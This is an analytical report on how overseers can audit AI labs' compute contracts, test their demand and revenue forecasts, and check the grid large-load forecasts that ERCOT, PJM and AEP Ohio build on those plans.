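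Checking a lab's filings against those of its counterparties still leaves gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's November 10 prospectus with what its suppliers, investors and hosts had filed during 2026. Only four of the 18 relationships appeared by name on both sides: Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Akamai disclosed a commitment by Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai. The payments may still be included in the prospectus's $900.9 billion total. An overseer who listed contracts from the prospectus alone would miss Akamai, and one who added Akamai's figure to the total might count it twice.

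Suppliers' filings also have gaps. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal with Anthropic, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a press release but not in its SEC filings. For a private lab such as OpenAI, an overseer should therefore search suppliers' press releases and landlords' filings as well as annual reports, and treat the result as a partial list.

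### Clauses an auditor should ask to see

With the contracts in hand, an auditor can calculate the firm amount for each one:

firm amount = minimum payments up to the earliest date the lab can leave + any exit fee.

If the lab cannot leave a contract early, its earliest exit date is the end of the contract. Payments that depend on delivery or financing should go in a separate column until the condition is met.

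A lab has good reason to resist handing over complete contracts, which contain the price per chip or per megawatt. A supplier that learned what its competitors charged could use this in the next negotiation. Most of the calculation doesn't need those prices, so the auditor could read the contracts at the lab's offices, or accept copies with unit prices blacked out, as long as the yearly minimums and the clauses described below remain legible.

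| Clause | What to establish |
|---|---|
| Minimum payment and true-up | The minimum for each year, and whether the lab can carry unused capacity into a later year |
| Start of payment | Whether the lab starts paying on a fixed date, on delivery or only when it accepts working chips |
| Conditions | Which permits, approvals or loans are still missing, and who pays if they never arrive |
| Late delivery | How long a delay must last before the lab can cancel or claim compensation |
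| Termination | Who can end the contract, from what date, with how much notice and at what cost |
| Options and renewals | The deadline and price of each option, and whether the contract renews automatically |
| Price changes | Annual escalators, fuel charges, interest and any cap on them |
| Subletting and transfer | Whether the lab can pass unused capacity to another company, and whether it stays liable |
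| Guarantees | Whose debts the lab has promised to cover, and who has promised to cover the lab's |
| Cross-default | Whether a missed payment on one contract lets other suppliers cancel theirs or demand early payment |
| Amendments | The date of every change, and whether it replaces or adds to the earlier minimum |

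## Testing a lab's forecast of its own demand

Contracts show what a lab must pay, but not whether it will need the capacity or earn enough to afford it. Both depend on future demand, and labs generally keep their demand forecasts private. But Anthropic's executives have described in interviews how they forecast demand, and the company's prospectus contains enough figures for an outsider to test some of the results.

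### From customers to gigawatts

Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* is a transcript of an interview with Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, who spends 30 to 40% of his time on compute. Anthropic estimates customer demand from the bottom up, adds the compute it needs for developing new models and for its own employees' use, then works through a range of scenarios for the next one to two years.

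Labs measure customer use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and usually charge businesses per million tokens. The capacity needed for customers is

serving capacity = tokens per year ÷ (tokens per gigawatt per year at full load × share of time in use).

Suppose a lab expects customers to use 100 quadrillion tokens next year. If a gigawatt could process 50 quadrillion at full load and is busy 60% of the time, the lab needs

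100 ÷ (50 × 0.6) ≈ 3.3 GW.

Adding 3 GW for training and research and 0.7 GW for the lab's own staff brings the total to 7 GW. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the total depends on efficiency. If better chips and software doubled the tokens per gigawatt, the total would fall to about 5.4 GW. If the lab then cut its prices and customers tripled their use, the total would rise to about 8.7 GW. Changes this large are realistic, because Rao said a new model is sometimes several times more efficient to run than the one before.

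Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, or 27% of the $8.9 billion compute bill that Downing calculated. Rao said that Anthropic sets a minimum amount of compute for model development and will not go below it even when that makes customers harder to serve. An overseer who tests only the customer forecast would miss most of the compute the lab plans to use.

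| Part of the forecast | What the lab estimates | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Customer use | Tokens per customer and number of customers | Revenue and large-customer counts, if the lab is listed; rarely token volumes |
| Price | Average revenue per million tokens | Published price lists, but not private discounts |
| Training and research | Size and number of planned runs | Past research spending, but not plans |
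| Internal use | Compute for the lab's own staff | Almost nothing without the lab's records |
| Efficiency gains | Tokens from the same chips after software improvements | Very little; a price cut is a weak hint |
| Chip improvements | Computing per megawatt for each new generation | Manufacturers' specifications and independent tests |
| Idle time | Share of capacity in use | Metered electricity, as a rough guide |

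An outsider can at least check whether the published inputs are consistent. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that Anthropic could earn more than $200 billion a year from 7 GW if its average price fell to $1 per million tokens. The firm also reported recent deals for Nvidia's newest chips at about $16 million per megawatt per year, so 7 GW would cost about $112 billion a year, or 56% of $200 billion. Earning $200 billion at $1 per million tokens would require selling 200 quadrillion tokens a year, and someone who doubts the estimate can ask whether customers would use that many.

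A lab's demand forecast is hard to check by seeing whether its computers are busy. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that a lab first decides how much compute to buy, and demand later determines how the lab divides it between customers and training. If customers use less than the lab expected, researchers can use the rest, so a data centre can run at full load even though the forecast that justified it was far too high.

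### How much to commit when demand is uncertain

Even a good forecast can leave a lab unsure how much demand it will face. The lab still has to choose one amount of capacity, which may be too much or too little. Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must order newspapers before knowing how many people will want one.

Let Cu be the cost of one missing unit of capacity, Co the cost of one unused unit, and F(q) the probability that demand is no more than q. A lab that has committed to q units and is considering one more will find it idle with probability F(q), at a cost of Co. It will need the unit with probability 1 − F(q), which saves it Cu. It should keep adding units until the two sides balance:

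Cu × (1 − F(q)) = Co × F(q), so F(q) = Cu ÷ (Cu + Co).

If a missing unit costs three times as much as an unused one, F(q) is 3 ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.75. The best commitment is the 75th percentile of demand, and demand will stay below that level three times out of four. A lab that follows this rule should expect spare capacity most of the time, so spare capacity alone does not show that it made a mistake.

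The answer depends heavily on what the lab would do in a shortage. Amodei gave Patel a simplified example in which $50 billion of compute for customers supports $150 billion of revenue. On those numbers, for each dollar of compute the lab is short, it loses $3 of sales but saves $1 on compute, so Cu is $2.

| What happens | Cu | Co | Best commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shortage loses sales; spare compute is worthless | $2.00 | $1.00 | 67th percentile |
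| A shortage loses sales; spare compute is worth half its cost in research | $2.00 | $0.50 | 80th percentile |
| The lab rents missing compute at a 50% premium; spare compute is worthless | $0.50 | $1.00 | 33rd percentile |

The 50% premium is an assumption, because Anthropic has not published the premium it pays for short-term compute. The actual premium was large enough to contribute to the company's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A lab has good reasons to commit early, because it cannot count on finding compute to rent during an industry-wide shortage, and customers who leave may not return.

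The formula also leaves out costs to others. Suppose Cu is $3 and Co is $1 for the lab, but each unused unit costs lenders, landlords or electricity customers another $1. The lab would choose the 75th percentile, while a planner who counted everyone's losses would choose 3 ÷ (3 + 2), the 60th. A shortage can also hurt outsiders, such as businesses that rely on the lab's models, and counting their losses would raise the planner's percentile. An overseer should therefore ask who would pay for unused capacity before criticising how much of it a lab might have.

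### Amodei's 10th-percentile rule

The newsvendor formula gives every lost dollar the same weight, but a loss that leaves a lab unable to pay its suppliers does much more harm per dollar than other losses.

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei said Anthropic wanted to buy an amount of compute it could pay for even in the 10th-percentile scenario, The Decoder reported. Only one outcome in ten would be worse. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he added that the company's margins largely determined its room for error.

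Amodei gave Patel an example of the danger. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood at around $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and Anthropic could in theory commit to $1 trillion of compute a year. If it did, and revenue reached only $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. With fivefold growth a year, revenue would be $250 billion. Amodei therefore accepted that Anthropic might be unable to serve all its customers if growth stayed at its recent pace.

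The rule limits what a lab pays, and it is easy to mistake this for a limit on capacity. Suppose that in its 10th-percentile scenario a lab would have $60 billion of revenue and $10 billion of other costs, and would be willing to use $30 billion of savings. It could pay

$60 billion − $10 billion + $30 billion = $80 billion

for compute. Amodei put the cost of a gigawatt at $10–15 billion a year, so at $12.5 billion the lab could afford 6.4 GW, even if customers in that scenario needed far less. If the newsvendor formula recommended 9 GW, the lab would stop at 6.4 GW. If the formula recommended 5 GW, the solvency limit would have no effect.

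This may explain why Rao's account sounds bolder than Amodei's. Rao said that Anthropic wants to plan towards the top end of its range of outcomes. A company can aim for high demand and still survive low demand if it has enough cash, high margins or contracts it can leave.

### Comparing next year's payments with revenue

Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion for compute in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes. Rijo reported third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, or about $67.8 billion a year at the same pace. If Anthropic stopped growing, its compute payments would therefore slightly exceed its revenue.

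In the first half of 2026 the $8.9 billion compute bill was about 55% of revenue. To keep to that share with $70.7 billion of payments, Anthropic would need revenue of

$70.7 billion ÷ 0.55 ≈ $129 billion,

nearly twice its current pace. The table shows what different growth rates would produce, starting from the third quarter.

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Payments as a share of revenue |
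|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68 billion | 104% |
| 10% | $87 billion | 82% |
| 27% | $128 billion | 55% |
| 47% | $195 billion | 36% |

Revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Growth could therefore slow considerably without pushing the share above 55%, but if it fell to 10% a quarter, there would be little left for wages and other costs.

The 55% benchmark is not very stable. Lorica (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO* that Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, which means compute spending fell from roughly 250% of revenue to 48%. To keep it at 48%, Anthropic would need about $147 billion of revenue. Missing that target would not by itself threaten the company, since it could accept a lower margin.

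The first-half compute bill is also somewhat uncertain. Kahn reported $9.7 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for research alone, which with the $2.4 billion for customers would make $12.1 billion. Forlini put the second quarter's compute at $5.6 billion, so a $12.1 billion total would mean $6.5 billion in the first quarter. The bill is unlikely to have fallen while revenue more than doubled, so $8.9 billion is the more plausible total. The $9.7 billion may include research costs other than compute.

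The payments and the compute bill also measure different things. Some of the $70.7 billion may pay for capacity that Anthropic will use later. But the figure seems to include SpaceX's fees only up to the earliest exit dates, so keeping that capacity all year would probably add more than $10 billion.

Anthropic can also pay from savings. It had about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, and a cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. It then raised more by selling shares in November. Failing the coverage test for one year would therefore be a warning about its margins, but the company would be unlikely to miss a payment.

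The years after that are a harder test. Payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. For those payments to equal 55% of revenue, the lab would need to bring in an average of about $213 billion a year, roughly three times its current pace.

These figures also allow a rough test of Amodei's rule. If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion a year from October 2026 to the end of 2030, Anthropic would receive about $288 billion and owe $451.6 billion for compute and other commitments. The gap of about $163 billion exceeds the $131 billion Mowshowitz reported, even before counting wages. Money from the share sale would narrow the gap, and some of the payments may never come due because they depend on other companies' financing or permits.

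So the rule probably holds only if Anthropic's 10th-percentile scenario includes some growth, more fundraising or the use of its exit rights. Some growth is a reasonable assumption, since Anthropic's revenue has just risen by 47% in three months. But Anthropic has not published the scenario, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company follows the rule. Amodei described the rule before Anthropic signed most of its current commitments, so an overseer should ask whether it still applies.

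### The $300 billion gap in Warren's letter

The $300 billion gap between OpenAI's commitments and its expected revenue comes from a footnote in the January 2026 letter from Senator Warren's office. The footnote takes revenue of $100 billion in 2028 and $200 billion in each of the next five years:

$1.4 trillion − ($100 billion + 5 × $200 billion) = $300 billion.

The commitments cover about eight years, but the revenue only six. Warren cites OpenAI's projections of $30 billion for 2026 and $60 billion for 2027 elsewhere in the letter, and including them narrows the gap to $210 billion. The footnote also uses $200 billion for 2029, although OpenAI expected to reach that level only by 2030. If revenue in 2029 were $150 billion, halfway between the projections for 2028 and 2030, the gap would widen to $260 billion.

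Other assumptions matter more than these corrections. Each row below changes one assumption, starting from the corrected gap of $260 billion.

| Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Revenue grows 20% a year after 2030 instead of staying flat | Surplus of about $14 billion |
| A tenth of the $1.4 trillion never becomes binding | Gap of $120 billion |
| Only 70% of revenue is available for these commitments | Gap of about $600 billion |
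| Revenue is a third higher in every year | Surplus of $120 billion |

Warren's method implicitly assumes that OpenAI spends every dollar of revenue on the commitments and nothing on salaries or other suppliers, which makes her estimate too low. But she also holds revenue flat from 2031 and leaves out money from investors, which makes it too high. The answer depends mainly on how fast OpenAI grows after 2030 and how much of its revenue it can spend on compute, and the letter contains no forecast of either.

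The total also doesn't show when the money would run short. If OpenAI paid $175 billion each year, the rate in Warren's letter, its payments would exceed its revenue by a combined $260 billion in 2026 and 2027. With the corrected revenue figures, the cumulative gap would peak at $360 billion at the end of 2029. Payments will probably start lower and rise as sites open, so OpenAI's payment schedule would be more useful than the total.

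Some of the inputs are now out of date. Cape Fear Advisors, citing leaked accounts, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion. Warren's $20 billion for 2025 was an annualised figure, which is higher than the year's actual revenue when sales are growing quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion by February 2026, according to Epoch AI. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) put the combined figure for OpenAI and Anthropic at about $100 billion. If Anthropic's share was about $60 billion, which is between its May figure and its third-quarter pace, OpenAI's was about $40 billion.

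OpenAI may therefore exceed its $30 billion projection for 2026. An extra $5 billion or $10 billion in one year would hardly change the gap, but proportionally higher revenue in every later year would change it a great deal.

OpenAI's commitments have also changed. It signed its 8 GW Ohio lease seven months after Warren's letter. At Amodei's $10–15 billion per gigawatt, a campus of that size would cost $80–120 billion a year once complete, including its chips. Some of it might replace capacity that OpenAI had already announced, so adding the whole cost to the $1.4 trillion could count that capacity twice. An overseer would need a current list of commitments from OpenAI to estimate the late-2026 gap reliably.

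### How past forecasts turned out

Anthropic has repeatedly underestimated its own revenue. Muppidi reported in *Anthropic Hikes 2026 Revenue Forecast 20%* that the company projected up to $18 billion for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027. It earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its third-quarter pace was already above the projection for 2027.

Amodei's public range was wider but still too low. Sources reported in December 2025 that he did not know whether Anthropic's 2026 revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion. It will be about $50.2 billion if the fourth quarter only matches the third.

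Forecasts over a few months have been more accurate. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic reportedly projected revenue of $10.9 billion and an operating profit of $559 million, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion, 6% higher, but profit was $974 million, 74% higher. A small error in the revenue forecast can cause a large error in the profit forecast because the lab has already committed to most of its costs.

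Profit forecasts also need a clear definition of profit. In July, Brookhart and colleagues expected Anthropic to make more than $1 billion in the third quarter, but the company reported an operating loss of $567 million. Without $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the forecast may have been right if it excluded those charges.

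Amodei said that Anthropic had not planned for its revenue to more than triple in a single quarter in early 2026, and that he did not expect that pace to continue.

This record makes it hard to dismiss a lab's forecast just because it looks high. If a regulator had insisted in early 2026 that Anthropic plan for $18 billion, Anthropic's later shortage would have been worse.

The record is less reassuring about commitments that run to 2030. Most of these forecasts covered the same company in the same year, so one unexpected surge in demand could have made them all too low. A company also has reason to give investors a number it expects to beat. Past underestimates therefore don't show that demand will keep exceeding forecasts once the forecasts have risen.

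### Why demand could still fall short

Anthropic expects its revenue growth to slow and warns that it may have to cut prices, according to Kahn. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use. At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to spend about $10.8 billion in the future. Even if all of that arrived within a year, it would cover only about 15% of the $70.7 billion of payments. Anthropic has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years, which reduces this mismatch.

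Rijo reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers now spend around nine times as much as they did a year earlier. The same customers could also cut back quickly. In June, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described a survey by the consultancy Bain of nearly 1,000 companies, in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%. Anthropic's revenue still grew by nearly half in the following quarter, but low savings may matter more when customers next review their budgets.

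A price war could increase a lab's need for compute while reducing the money it has to pay for it. If a lab halved its prices and customers used 50% more tokens, it would need 50% more capacity at the same efficiency, but its revenue would fall by 25%. A lab could therefore forecast its compute needs correctly and still be badly wrong about its revenue.

A lab's demand also depends partly on its competitors. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to complaints about its models and a strong new model from OpenAI. If three labs each plan for half of the market, at least one will have too much capacity, even if each forecast looks sensible by itself. A regulator that received all three forecasts in confidence could add them up, which no lab can do.

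### What to ask for

An overseer should request the forecast that the lab's board saw when it approved each large contract, with its date. A version prepared later for a regulator may leave out the doubts that mattered at the time. The request should cover these questions:

1. How much capacity did the forecast assign to customers, training, research and the lab's own staff?
2. What prices, efficiency gains and idle time did it assume for each year?
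3. What market share did it assume, and for a market of what size?
4. What would a missing unit and an unused unit cost the lab, and who else would lose money?
5. What revenue did the lab treat as its 10th percentile, and how would it pay its bills in that case?
6. Which contracts would it end first, and how much would it still owe?

The lab should then recalculate its capacity, revenue, payments and cash for each quarter to the end of 2030 under at least four scenarios. The first should keep revenue flat. The second should halve prices while customers use 50% more tokens. The third should delay the expected growth by a year, because Amodei told Patel that a forecast wrong by that much could bankrupt a company. The fourth should double demand, to show the overseer what the lab would lose by buying too little compute.

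Back-tests, which compare a lab's old forecasts with what happened, would show how far to trust its new ones. The lab should provide the forecasts it made one and two years ahead, since it has to commit to capacity that early. It should also separate errors in customer use from errors in price and efficiency. Otherwise, two large errors could cancel out and make the forecast look accurate.

Forecasts with percentiles are easier to score. FutureSearch, for example, published a range of dates for Anthropic's stock market listing, with November 18, 2026 as the 10th percentile and November 24 as the median. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18. One early result proves little. Across 20 independent, well-calibrated forecasts, about two outcomes should fall below the 10th percentile and about two above the 90th. If ten were above the 90th, the lab's forecasts would be far too low. A young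 lab will not have 20 independent forecasts, so an overseer should treat a good score as weak evidence.

Back-tests can also be run without revealing commercial secrets. An auditor could inspect the forecasts at the lab's offices and publish only the percentage errors. This could show the public, for example, that two-year forecasts had typically been 40% too low, without telling rivals and landlords how much compute the lab wants next.

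## Testing the electricity forecasts built on these plans

A lab's demand forecast usually reaches the electricity system as a large-load request, an application to connect a very large user to the grid. A landlord or project company often files the request without including the forecast that prompted it. Utilities and grid operators use these requests to estimate future electricity demand, then plan power plants and lines to meet it. Other customers may pay for any capacity the data centres don't use, so a state utility commission needs to know how much of the requested load is likely to appear.

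### From a request to a power line

A developer asks the local utility for a certain number of megawatts starting on a certain date. The utility studies what it would have to build and reports the request to the grid operator, which balances supply and demand across a region. PJM, a grid operator whose region includes Ohio, collects these reports in the summer, examines them in the autumn and publishes its load forecast in January (Mooney, 2025, *Load Adjustment Requests Summary for 2026 Load Forecast*).

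PJM starts with a statistical model of how electricity use varies with weather, the economy and household equipment. The model cannot predict a sudden increase in data centres from past trends, so PJM adds their demand separately. It also checks that the model doesn't already count the demand a utility wants to add. When the utility Duke asked PJM to raise the forecast to cover new manufacturing, PJM refused because its economic data already included industrial growth.

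The forecast affects customers' bills in two main ways. First, planners simulate the grid with the forecast load, find the lines that would overload and approve new ones. Utilities then recover the cost from customers, usually over decades. Second, PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. If the forecast is higher, PJM buys more capacity, usually at a higher price, and customers pay for it even if the data centres open late.

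Texas has no capacity auction, so investors there bear more of the risk of building an unneeded power plant, but customers still pay for transmission. In December 2025 the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), approved lines and other projects estimated to cost $9 billion, partly because of growth in large loads, according to *Predicting the Unpredictable* by Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues.

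### Why requests exceed what developers build

An early place in the queue for a grid connection is valuable and has often been cheap to get. A developer that doesn't know which of four sites will get power first can apply at all four and build at one. Developers competing for the same tenant can also create duplicate requests. If a lab wants one gigawatt and four developers bid for the contract, four utilities could each receive a one-gigawatt request from a different developer. Each request may be sincere. The lab could identify the duplicates, but no utility could find them in its own records.

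Some developers secure land and a place in the queue before looking for a customer, so their requests may never become actual demand. Other requests are for the full size of a campus that will take years to fill. Projects also run late. *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (Vegas, Rickerson and Scheel, 2025) found that large loads due in Texas between 2022 and 2024 entered service about 220 days late on average.

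The forecast total also depends on what evidence of future load the grid operator accepts. After a 2023 state law, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, began to accept load without a signed connection agreement if a utility officer vouched for it in a letter. Between the 2024 and 2025 forecasts, the number of these "officer letter" loads expected by 2030 rose from 92 to 281, and forecast data-centre growth for 2030 rose from 29.6 GW to 78.0 GW. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting, because 17 utilities responded in 2025, compared with seven the year before.

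Rosenberg and colleagues, a team from ERCOT and the consultancy DNV, checked 40 of 244 Texas connection requests against sources such as permits, satellite images and local press. They concluded that these 40 included most of the viable projects on the list.

### The adjustment formula

To turn requests into expected load, a forecaster can calculate

expected load = distinct requests × probability of completion × share ramped up by the target year × average use.

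Suppose a utility has ten requests of 1 GW each, and four are duplicates. That leaves 6 GW. If half of this capacity is likely to be completed, sites will have reached 60% of their full size by the target year, and they use 80% of what they have installed, then

6 GW × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44 GW.

The expected load is about a seventh of the 10 GW requested. Errors in the formula compound, so raising each of the three percentages by ten points would increase the result by 58%, to 2.27 GW. A commission should therefore ask for the evidence behind each percentage, because a utility could change the total substantially by choosing slightly different ones.

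The result is also only an average. In this example, each completed site adds 0.48 GW. If the six sites succeed or fail independently, there is an 11% chance that at least five are completed and the load reaches 2.4 GW or more. Independence is doubtful, though, because many sites depend on the same few labs. If all six depended on one lab's success, the load would be either zero or 2.88 GW, with equal probability. The average would still be 1.44 GW, but grid capacity built for that amount would either go unused or meet only half the load.

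Average use is the right measure for estimating energy sales. To plan regional power plants, planners need to know the share that data centres will draw in the hour of highest demand. The line to a single campus has to carry the campus's full contracted load, even if the campus rarely draws that much.

### How ERCOT discounts its requests

In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast using the large-load requests that utilities had reported. Without new large loads, peak demand would rise from about 98 GW in 2026 to 111 GW in 2032, as Reuters' *ERCOT sees surge in power demand by 2030s amid data center growth* (2026) reported. With them, it would reach about 368 GW. The requests added about 256 GW, more than twice the rest of the state's demand. ERCOT (2026) acknowledged in its June newsletter that few stakeholders considered the total credible for planning.

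ERCOT had faced a smaller version of this problem a year earlier, when its raw forecast for 2031 was 218 GW. It compared past requests with what had happened and found that data centres drew 49.8% of the power they had requested. Of the load in officer letters that was due in 2024, 55.4% was in service by February 2025. Haesler (2025), in *2025 RTP Load Update*, applied both percentages to a data centre supported only by an officer letter:

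100 MW × 0.554 × 0.498 = 27.6 MW.

ERCOT counted contracted loads in full for transmission planning. Its adjusted forecast for 2031 was 150–156 GW, about 30% below the raw figure.

These percentages are useful because they come from real projects, but they don't fit the formula exactly. A site that was late in February 2025 may have opened in June, so the 55.4% mixes cancellations with delays. The 49.8% may include sites that were still filling up. If it also includes sites that had not opened at all, multiplying the two percentages discounts for the same failures twice. ERCOT was even more cautious in its own budget, where it estimated the energy sales that would fund its fees by counting only 20% of officer-letter load and assuming a delay of a full year.

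In May 2026, ERCOT gave the Public Utility Commission of Texas two ways to adjust the new forecast, according to ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026). One again used the share of past projects that had opened. The other used Batch Zero, a one-time study that considers requests of 75 MW or more together instead of one by one. On June 18, the commission chose Batch Zero and told ERCOT to count the study's "base load", meaning mature projects that had already been through full studies. Batch Zero determines how much power the grid can supply to less advanced projects, and the rest wait for a later batch.

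Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, gave a preliminary count at July 28.

| Status in Batch Zero | Projects | Requested load |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW |
| Eligible, category undecided | 49 | 25 GW |
| Eligible for study | 127 | 114 GW |
| Excluded, no technical model submitted | 47 | 20 GW |
| Excluded, no qualifying earlier study | 315 | 274 GW |

The entry rules removed more than half of the requested load. About 205 GW was still eligible for base-load treatment or study, far more than the "roughly 100+ GW" ERCOT had predicted in June.

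An outsider can estimate the adjusted 2032 peak at roughly 176 to 201 GW. The low end is the 65 GW of base load plus the 111 GW of other demand, and the high end also includes the undecided 25 GW. The real figure should be lower if some of those sites are already running or will still be ramping up in 2032. As a crude check, applying the 27.6% from 2025 to all 256 GW of requested load gives about 71 GW, close to the 65 GW of base load. That percentage was meant only for data centres with officer letters, so the agreement may be partly luck.

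### The Texas audit

The final adjustment is late because on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking connections. ERCOT stopped approving connections to live power for new data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more while it checked whether projects met the Batch Zero rules. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) told clients that ERCOT had issued conditional classifications on September 3 and that developers had three business days to dispute a change.

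Many of the rules had required only an attestation, a developer's formal declaration that it had, for instance, ordered equipment with long delivery times. ERCOT's audit plan (2026) lists documents that could support each declaration, including purchase orders, construction contracts and a binding contract with the end customer. Developers also have to disclose substantially similar requests elsewhere. ERCOT can inspect some sites that are due to start soon, and it will disqualify projects that fail the check or don't respond.

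The requirement to prove site control, the right to use the land, is weaker than it sounds because a developer can meet it with an option agreement. The developer has paid something for the option but can still abandon the site. A contract with an end customer is better evidence of demand, especially if the customer is a lab with its own binding commitment.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026) reports that ERCOT had responses from 433 of 465 loads by November 5, which represented about 177 GW of requests. A response does not mean a project has passed. ERCOT's report is due December 10, and the commission is scheduled to consider it a week later.

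### How PJM discounts its requests

PJM divides requests into firm and non-firm. A firm project generally has a signed service agreement or construction commitment, and only firm projects can affect the capacity auction. For its 2026 forecast, PJM assumed that a data centre takes at least three years to reach full demand and then uses 70% of its capacity, unless the utility had evidence for another figure. In most zones, it counted none of the demand from non-firm projects before 2030 and half of it afterwards.

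PJM then compared the total with national projections. It estimated that its region had about 40% of the country's data centres in 2025 and that national forecasts supported growth of up to about 30 GW there by 2030. The non-firm requests far exceeded what could fit within that growth, so PJM reduced them again. A top-down check like this can catch duplicate requests that no single utility would notice, but its accuracy depends on the national forecasts.

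The table shows how a 1,000 MW data centre would fare under each method.

| Method | With a signed contract | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, 2025 transmission planning | 1,000 MW | 276 MW, with an officer letter |
| ERCOT, 2026 Batch Zero | Full request if it qualifies as base load | Full request if it qualifies as base load |
| PJM, 2026 forecast | 700 MW after at least three years | Zero before 2030, then at most 350 MW in most zones |

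PJM made exceptions, including one for AEP, a utility whose zone includes much of Ohio. AEP had already cut its non-firm requests by more than half, so PJM accepted its total without halving it again. A commission should ask whether a utility has already discounted its figures. Otherwise, they could be discounted twice, by both the utility and the grid operator, or not at all.

The stricter checks had a modest effect on the overall forecast. PJM cut its projected peak for summer 2028 by 4,414 MW, or 2.6%, POWER Magazine reported, and part of that came from changes to the economic and electric vehicle forecasts. But over the longer term, PJM now expects its summer peak to grow by 3.6% a year, up from 3.1% in the previous forecast, and reach about 222 GW in 2036, according to Utility Dive.

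PJM plans to examine data centres more closely for its 2027 forecast. *Inputs and Modeling* (Mooney, 2026) lists an independent data-centre forecast and an informal review by the states. A new form for utilities (PJM, 2026) covers permits, deposits, contract length, minimum demand, exit fees and the probability that the project will materialise.

### Forecasts compared with actual load

ERCOT's raw forecasts have been too high even a year ahead. Its April 2025 raw forecast for 2026 was 109 GW, about 20% above the record demand of 91 GW that Utility Dive reported for July 22, 2026. Persistent heat pushed up electricity use that summer.

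For four zones, PJM's 2026 *PJM Load Forecast Accuracy Report* allows a comparison of the large loads that PJM had forecast for July 2025 with what utilities measured.

| Zone | Forecast | Actual | Actual compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, mainly Virginia | 4,970 MW | 5,563 MW | 12% higher |
| AEP, including much of Ohio | 1,761 MW | 1,726 MW | 2% lower |
| Commonwealth Edison, northern Illinois | 546 MW | 623 MW | 14% higher |
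| Public Service Electric and Gas, New Jersey | 289 MW | 255 MW | 12% lower |
| Total | 7,566 MW | 8,167 MW | 8% higher |

PJM had underestimated the load in the largest data-centre market in the world. But this was an easy test, because PJM made the forecast only months before the summer, with most of the sites already running. It is weak evidence of whether the forecast for 2032 is right. Boyd (2026) cautions in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may include loads other than data centres, so the comparison is also imperfect. PJM intends to publish the comparison every May, which will make longer-range tests possible.

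Both operators' assumptions about use also need testing. Rosenberg and colleagues analysed meter readings from 54 Texas data centres and found that average use was 20% of the approved connection in the first 1,000 days and about 30% after 2,000 days, both far below PJM's 70%. However, the sample includes cryptocurrency mines and older kinds of data centre, and PJM's figure is for demand rather than average energy use. AI campuses may well use more of their capacity, since Epoch AI expects data centres to draw 60–80% of theirs on average. Meter readings from AI sites alone would be more useful than any of these numbers.

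### How a large-load tariff works

A forecaster can discount doubtful requests, but a utility can also use a large-load tariff to make them more expensive to file. The tariff usually works in this order:

1. The developer shows that it controls the site and pays for the utility's study.
2. It posts a deposit or other security, which the utility can keep if the project fails.
3. It signs a contract for a stated capacity, with a schedule for reaching it.
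4. It pays a minimum bill each month, even if it uses less power than it reserved.
5. It pays an exit fee if it cancels or leaves early.

AEP Ohio, the utility that serves the area of OpenAI's planned campus, has one of the best-known tariffs for large data centres. Ohio's utility commission approved it in July 2025, and it applies to new data centres above 25 MW. For up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years, customers must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve. They must also prove they can afford this, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel. A data centre that reserves 1,000 MW but draws only 500 MW would still be billed for 850 MW after its ramp-up.

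AEP Ohio had about 30 GW of data-centre requests before the tariff and reported about 13 GW after it took effect. More than half of the requested load disappeared once applicants had to back it with money, which suggests that much of it was speculative or duplicated. Some of the developers who withdrew may have had real plans but moved to another state or chose to generate their own power. The comparison also doesn't isolate the tariff's effect from that of other changes during that year, including the end of AEP Ohio's moratorium on new data-centre agreements.

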